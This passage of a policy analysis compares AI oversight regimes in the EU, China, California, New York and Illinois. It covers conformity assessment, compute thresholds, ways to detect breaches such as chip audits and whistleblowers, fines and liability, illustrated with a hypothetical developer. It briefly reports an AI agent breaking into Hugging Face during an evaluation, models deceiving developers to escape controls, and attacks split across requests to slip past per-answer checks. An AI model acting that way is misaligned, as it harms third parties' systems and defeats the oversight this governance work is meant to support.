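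The declaration has legal force. The firm that signs it accepts responsibility for the tool's compliance and must keep the supporting file for ten years. National authorities can demand the file, test the tool, and order the firm to correct it or take it off the market. If a rejected applicant complains, an authority can compare the checks described in the file with the ones the firm carried out.

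Some systems need an outside certifier, which European law calls a notified body because a national government has approved it and notified the European Commission. AI in an already regulated product follows that product's certification procedure. For example, software that helps diagnose cancer generally needs a notified body because medical device law requires one. Providers of biometric systems such as face recognition may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards.

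TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it missed the fraud at PIP, the breast-implant manufacturer. AI providers will choose and pay their own notified bodies, as PIP did. The AI Act gives notified bodies more to do in biometric cases, where they must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. A certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial change requires a new assessment. Replacing Tarn 2 with Tarn 3 could count as such a change unless the provider had planned for it in the original assessment.

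### Late standards and later deadlines

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how many mistakes the recruitment firm's tool may make. Technical standards are supposed to supply this detail, and the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Following a standard is optional, but a small firm would probably be taking a risk by relying on its own interpretation.

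The standards and many of the national arrangements for approving notified bodies were not ready in time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, cites both delays as the reason for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. According to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation postpones those duties by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products.

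| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
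| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring, education, credit and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |

The Omnibus did not change some important dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the law firm CMS, and the think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026. The amendment did change which law applies to some products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reports that the EU moved machinery to a "sectoral approach", under which the rules for AI in machines come mainly through machinery law.

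The delay was reasonable in one respect, since a firm cannot properly assess itself against unfinished criteria. But job applicants will wait another 16 months for protection because the standards bodies were slow. The EU could have applied the simpler duties on time, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight, and postponed only those that depended heavily on the missing standards.

The new ban on intimate images does not rely on an assessment before release. It covers systems intended to make such images, and also general image generators if anyone can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images with them because the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, providers can choose their safeguards, but these should match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. An authority can check this fairly easily by trying known methods of producing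 such images on the public product.

### European duties for general-purpose models

Tarnbrook has separate duties as the developer of Tarn 2. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The recruitment firm can therefore demand the facts about Tarn 2 that it needs for its own assessment, which should help with the kind of obstruction Michigan's auditors met.

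The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and must reduce any systemic risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

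The Act does not explain how to meet these requirements, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way. A signatory writes a safety framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

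The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve the release, so Tarnbrook could send the report on Monday and start selling Tarn 2 on Tuesday. Only the Act is legally binding, and Tarnbrook follows the code as evidence that it complies. If it stops following its framework, it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

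Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and interview staff. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can examine the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require Tarnbrook to block the split-up attack. The Commission can also impose fines and restrict Tarn 2 or have it withdrawn from the European market. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the Omnibus changes. The office will supervise most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as Tarnbrook's chatbot, while national authorities supervise the recruitment firm.

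A European official could therefore reject Tarnbrook's definition of an "ordinary" user as too narrow, as well as check whether the company had applied it. But by December 2026 the office had held this power for only four months. In the year before it gained the power, the Commission had promised to help signatories comply instead of penalising them for not complying fully at the start. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, the Commission acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X, the social network that offered Grok.

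### What Chinese officials test

China began with a register of recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to notify the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, within ten working days of launching a service. They must state what kind of algorithm the service uses and for what purpose, and submit their own assessment of the risks.

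Generative AI faces a stricter check. Interim rules that took effect in August 2023 require public services with the same kind of influence to undergo a security assessment as well as file their algorithms. In practice, a chatbot developer applies to the CAC's provincial office before launch. It submits its self-assessment, lists of blocked keywords and test questions, and gives officials an account to try the model. The provincial office runs its own tests and passes the application to the national regulator. Although the Chinese term for the process means "filing", it works as prior approval, because a developer cannot lawfully launch until officials accept the filing.

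A technical document from 2024 sets out what the self-assessment must cover. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Developers have to meet numerical targets:

- People must inspect at least 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable.
- At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
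- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer, including some about Chinese history and politics.

The last target stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything. A similar national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

Chinese officials then check much of this themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were testing models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance with large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. After approval, officials can still inspect the service and demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms, and the company must correct and report illegal output.

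By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. So a state can examine many AI products before release if it standardises the tests and has many local offices. The published list leaves out how many applicants officials turned away and how long the others waited.

The tests are much better suited to finding frequent, visible faults than to preventing rare catastrophes. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which would be far too lenient if the questions were about biological weapons. Checking answers one at a time would probably also miss an attack split across several requests, since each answer looks innocent. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public in China.

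*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a largely Chinese group of experts with some foreign contributors, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against limits set in advance. Its review of public information on 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report does not represent any government's position, but its proposals are closer to the European code than to the CAC's question lists.

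### California and New York enforce the company's own rules

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework describing how they recognise and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and handle the dangers of using models internally. They have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, but the law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a California Assembly analysis. It also does not require official approval.

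Two further provisions give these requirements legal force. The developer must follow its published framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking either rule can bring a fine. Tarnbrook could weaken its promise about cyberattacks, but it would have to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Legally requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks gives them some reason to promise less, or to promise it vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI, which had written the framework itself, replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work autonomously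 for long periods. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so promises that appear only in that policy may not be legally binding.

The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. This should make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what they submit.

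*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, defends this approach because lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore first makes companies supply evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules.

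But California removed much of the verification before passing the law. The California Assembly (2025) records that amendments dropped mandatory independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. The remaining verification relies heavily on the developer's own account. Illinois has since required audits.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. New York's law is still stricter in places. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's Department of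 Financial Services will oversee the law.

### A break-in below the reporting threshold

The first prominent test of California's incident rules went badly. After OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The break-in fell outside the definition of a reportable incident because it injured nobody and happened during an evaluation. A developer must report a loss of control, or the theft or alteration of a model's weights, only if it causes death or injury. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk only once a disaster has happened. It must report a model that deceives it to escape controls only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

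OpenAI disclosed the incident even though California's law did not require it to. The law is meant to collect evidence about new risks, and this was one of the most informative events of the law's first year. California's definition excludes most near misses, although aviation regulators learn a great deal from theirs. The European code is broader. It asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, which arguably includes a model attacking someone else's system.

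Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom has since moved some way in that direction. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations from a state agency that had consulted experts including Gillian Hadfield. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and expand incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to develop its own successors. If lawmakers adopted all the recommendations, developers would no longer choose their own criteria, and California's regime would be stronger than the EU's in some respects.

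### Do the compute thresholds still find the frontier?

The European and American laws both use training computation to decide which models deserve special attention. Lawmakers chose this measure because developers can estimate it before training ends and because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended training computation as a first filter but advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

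In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, so these models fall below the threshold even on that broader count. One reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

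If any of Anthropic's models exceeded 10²⁶ operations in training, the company is a large frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires the framework and transparency reports only for frontier models, and a model below that threshold doesn't count as one, however capable it is. Anthropic could therefore release many of its Claude models in California without the report required for a larger and possibly weaker model. It publishes detailed reports anyway, but SB 53 would not require a less open company with equally efficient methods to do so.

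Europe's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models. If Tarn 2 took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, Tarnbrook would have to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risks, but Tarn 2 would not count as a frontier model in California or New York. Europe's threshold may not cover most of these models for long. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the European threshold too.

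A lower threshold covers models that don't warrant concern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense if the largest models are the dangerous ones, but Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a higher threshold would exclude some of the most capable models.

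Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would leave out almost the same Claude models as California's fixed threshold. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the relative threshold would be about 9.4 × 10²⁵.

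Outsiders also have trouble checking the figure. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate. Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. To find out whether a developer had crossed the threshold, a regulator would have to ask the developer or inspect its records.

Another possible yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set common limits for developers. But Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A legal threshold based on loss alone could miss a model that gained its dangerous skills in that later stage.

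European law already partly addresses this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California has to change its statute. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, according to *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

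The department could recommend identifying the companies by revenue and research spending, which accountants already check, and applying the duties to each company's most capable models, however much computation they took. Tarnbrook would then have to report on Tarn 2 because it was the company's best model. A small developer with an unusually efficient method could still escape the duties, so the state would also need a power like the Commission's to designate a model after tests showed it was dangerous.

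## How could breaches be detected and punished?

Tarnbrook could break most of these laws without anyone outside the company noticing. Suppose its safety framework promises a full round of adversarial testing before every major update to Tarn 2, but Tarnbrook skips the tests and launches an update two weeks early because Oxmere is about to release a better model. This would be illegal in California, where large developers must follow their own frameworks, but the state could punish Tarnbrook only if it found out.

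### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator can learn from incident reports what went wrong and when, but only if the event meets the legal definition. California usually allows 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if someone may be about to die, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define an incident in almost the same words as California, so neither law would be likely to cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. None of the three states' laws counts skipping a test as an incident.

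Reports can also arrive late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, according to a Euractiv headline, so his complaint may have been about timing.

The testers whose work Tarnbrook cancelled know about the breach at once. Illinois will forbid developers to punish "covered employees" for telling officials about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers will also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the reports every quarter to their directors, except any director a report accuses. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue, according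 to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labour law.

A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who hears about the cancelled tests would have to rely on more general protections. Whistleblowers also cannot report a fault that nobody has recognised, and staff who own valuable shares in the company have a strong reason to keep quiet. The EU has opened a wider set of channels, including a whistleblower tool, a complaints form for the public and a route for companies that build on someone else's model. The recruitment firm could use this last route if Tarnbrook refused to hand over its documentation.

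### Inspections

An inspector who asked for the update's test records would find the gap immediately, unless Tarnbrook forged them. The European AI Office has begun to ask developers for such information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

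The main limit on detecting breaches is staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can read what developers submit, but it will have trouble identifying omissions.

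The American states have less power to detect breaches. SB 53 provides for no routine inspections. Illinois will have private auditors from 2028, who may read unredacted documents. But under the text that the state Senate passed, the developer redacts the auditor's report before officials see it. The redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but the developer initially decides what is necessary.

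### Cloud providers and chip records

The methods described so far depend on people at the company telling the truth or turning against it. Large training runs also leave physical evidence, because they need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Many developers rent some of their chips from cloud companies, which know who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, but usually not what it is computing. A rule that made cloud companies report very large jobs could expose a developer that had never registered. It would miss companies that own their data centres, and a customer could evade it by splitting a job among several providers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers. The department proposed one in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year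 later.

Inspectors could also use data-centre records to calculate the largest training run a company could have hidden. Suppose Tarnbrook has 20,000 chips, and each sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. If an inspector can account for all but ten days of the chips' time this year, the largest run Tarnbrook could have hidden is about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold.

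The inspector needs a way to check the records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The inspector learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's secrets stay safe. If a hidden run occupied 5% of Tarnbrook's chips, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of testing at least one of them, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

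Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) goes further, proposing that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training and that the developer keep a full record of the run. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the training to check that the record produces those fingerprints. This would show roughly how Tarnbrook trained a model as well as how much computation it used.

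None of this works for chips that the inspector does not know about. Belfield suggests a registry in which every advanced chip has its own number, with random audits to confirm that the owner still has it. This is more practical than it may sound, because many of the steps in making such chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. The full system is still a proposal, and Belfield expected institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build.

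It also depends on the assumption that dangerous models need enormous amounts of computation. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case, and Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that algorithms are already improving. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because much of it involves the model generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Chip records also would not reveal Tarnbrook's skipped tests, which left no obvious trace in a data centre.

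### When does a fine deter?

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave economists a simple way to think about deterrence. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the probability of detection, *p*, times the penalty, *F*, exceeds the gain from breaking it, *g*:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Suppose launching two weeks early is worth $30 million to Tarnbrook, which has a turnover of $2 billion a year. Both figures are invented.

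In Illustration 1, the fine is capped at $1 million per violation. Even if the state were certain to detect the breach, Tarnbrook would pay $1 million and keep $29 million, so better detection alone cannot make the breach unprofitable. Even with certain detection, a court would have to find more than 30 separate violations and impose the maximum fine for each.

In Illustration 2, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $60 million, so breaking the rule stops being profitable once the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 30/60, or 50%. That is a high chance for a breach that only a few testers know about. If the regulator would catch one such breach in five, the expected fine is $12 million, and Tarnbrook still profits from breaking the rule.

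Both illustrations overstate the threat of a fine by assuming that the regulator imposes the maximum quickly. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023, and took two years to impose a fine of €120 million. However, a fine is rarely the only consequence of a breach. Tarnbrook might also lose customers and recruits, and a manager who doesn't want to explain himself in court may obey a rule even when breaking it would be more profitable. But these consequences, like the fine, arise only if someone discovers the breach.

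### How high the ceilings are

| Law | Maximum fine | Who can impose or seek it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general, in court |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, in court |
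| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with audits from 2028) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The attorney general, in court |

The maximum European fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, which owns Google, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph. Christoph adds that the 3% ceiling is still lower than the 6% under the Digital Services Act and the 4% under Europe's data protection law.

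New York originally set its penalty ceilings at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Lawmakers then cut both by 90% to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In the Tarnbrook example, even the old ceiling for a first violation would have been too low. The old ceiling for repeat violations would only have equaled the gain, even if detection were certain.

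The state laws also have a gap in their penalties. All three forbid frontier developers of any size to make false statements about catastrophic risk and require them to report incidents. But the penalty clauses, including the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, apply only to large developers. A company below the $500 million revenue threshold that trained a frontier model and lied about its dangers would be breaking the law, but these clauses set no fine for it.

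### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should have a range of sanctions, arranged as a pyramid. The wide base is advice and persuasion, which regulators use most often. Above them come warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up a step if the company does not cooperate, and comes down again when it does.

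Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies differ, and so do the people inside them. A regulator that begins with punishment antagonises those who would have put things right when asked, but if it only persuades, the cynical ones take advantage. A regulator known to be willing to escalate can settle most cases by persuasion. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom, for example, had little effect until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant.

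Gaps in a regulator's range of sanctions weaken enforcement. If a regulator has only a drastic sanction, companies know that it will hardly ever dare to use it, and they can ignore anything short of that. If it has only mild sanctions, companies can treat them as a business expense.

| Step | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and persuasion | Technical dialogues with developers | No formal procedure |
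| Binding promises | The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding | None |
| Order to repair | Yes | None |
| Fine | Yes | Yes, through a court |
| Criminal penalty | None | None |
| Suspension or withdrawal of a model | Yes | None |
| Loss of licence | No licence to lose | No licence to lose |

The EU has most levels of the pyramid. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when talking is not enough. The power to withdraw a model has much of the effect of a licence. If Tarnbrook earned a quarter of its $2 billion in Europe, a month off the European market would cost it about $42 million in sales, which is not far below the maximum fine. In September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, publicly raised the possibility of recalling models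 after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had done so in connection with specific events. It is unclear whether the Commission would withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use at work, and developers are surely wondering about this too.

States can fine developers but have few milder or harsher penalties. New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence requirement, but the New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets the fine for not filing at only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The federal government lacked an intermediate measure in June, when it went from a request to a directive that took two models offline worldwide.

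The pyramid suits AI less well in one respect. It depends on the regulator and the company dealing with each other many times, and on early breaches being survivable. Late paperwork is survivable, and perhaps Tarnbrook's skipped tests are too. But if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator would have to start much nearer the top of the pyramid.

### New York City's hiring audits

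New York City has been trying to enforce an AI audit law for longer than anyone else. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers had published audit reports and notices to applicants. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

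The low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it uses a tool in one of these ways. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

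The published audits looked suspiciously good. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad result, because it could bring a discrimination suit. The fine for withholding it is at most $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day, and there is no fine if nobody complains.

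New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all of those were real violations, the city caught about 6% of them, and a fine would have to be roughly 17 times the gain from a violation to deter anyone. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

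More staff would help with the missed violations, but not with null compliance, which comes from letting companies decide privately whether a law covers them. The frontier laws have the same weakness. If Tarnbrook publishes no transparency report for a new model, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke SB 53 or trained the model with just under 10²⁶ operations. A simple remedy would be to require developers that claim an exemption to file their reasons with the regulator, with penalties for false statements.

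### Models that never leave the company

A model that Tarnbrook uses only internally has no customers to complain about it and no public version to test. New York and Illinois will require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That is useful, but the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators are better placed to notice problems, and chip records might show that a large run took place even if no product was released.

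Punishment is also difficult, since there are no sales to suspend. A regulator could fine the company or act against its other products. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight, which would apply to a developer whether or not it sold anything.

### Released weights

Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The threat of a fine therefore has to deter breaches before publication.

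After that, regulators can act only against whoever passes the model on or runs it. Websites that host models could delete a dangerous one, and cloud companies could refuse to run it for customers. Neither step would stop someone who has a copy and enough chips of their own to run it. The law may also not cover the person who removes the safeguards. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

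### Foreign developers

Both the EU and New York claim authority over foreign companies. The AI Act covers providers worldwide that offer their models in Europe, and the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. These claims work well against a company that has offices, bank accounts or paying customers in the territory. Tarnbrook would pay a European fine because it wants to keep selling in Europe.

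A developer with none of these can ignore the fine. If it sells access over the internet, a government can try to block the service. If it has published the weights, there is no service to block, and a local company can legally build on the model even if the developer has never responded to regulators. Inspectors cannot enter the developer's data centres without the consent of its home government.

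Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to check whether each country regulates frontier AI properly. Countries that failed the check would be unable to import advanced chips. That would give governments a reason to police their own developers, but only while their countries could not make or smuggle enough chips to do without imports.

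## How should certification affect legal liability and insurance?

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody gets hurt, while tort law makes a company pay the people it has harmed. If a verifier certifies Tarn 2 and a criminal then uses the model to wreck a factory, a court will have to decide how much weight to give the certificate. That decision will affect whether developers seek certificates, how careful they are once they have one, and whether anyone will insure them.

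### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm it causes by taking less than reasonable care. Economists usually call a company careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. The paper argues that even voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to judge what was reasonable.

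A person harmed by AI has to prove that the developer was careless, but most of the evidence is inside the company. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, AI developers are currently liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution and the victim can show that it would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI is too new to have many such precautions.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A safe harbour instead protects a company that has met a stated standard. It can block a claim completely or make the claim harder to win.

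In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for deciding when to rely on lawsuits and when on regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, developers know their models best, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could bankrupt the developer, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used, and both problems favour regulation.

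Shavell concluded in a companion paper that using both regulation and liability is generally best. A regulator who cannot tell how risky each company is has to set the same minimum standard for all of them. That standard restrains companies too poor to be deterred by lawsuits, while liability gives the riskier ones a reason to do more than the minimum.

### A $50 billion harm and $10 billion in assets

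Suppose Tarnbrook has $10 billion in assets, and there is a 1% chance each year that Tarn 2 will cause $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. But Tarnbrook can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year, even under strict liability and even if every victim sues. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". If the disaster happened, the victims would not be compensated for the other $40 billion.

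Suppose a new safeguard would halve the risk and cost $200 million a year. It would be worth having because it would prevent $250 million of expected harm. But it would save Tarnbrook only $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would reject it. If the victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the harm to Tarn 2 and winning, the saving would fall to $25 million.

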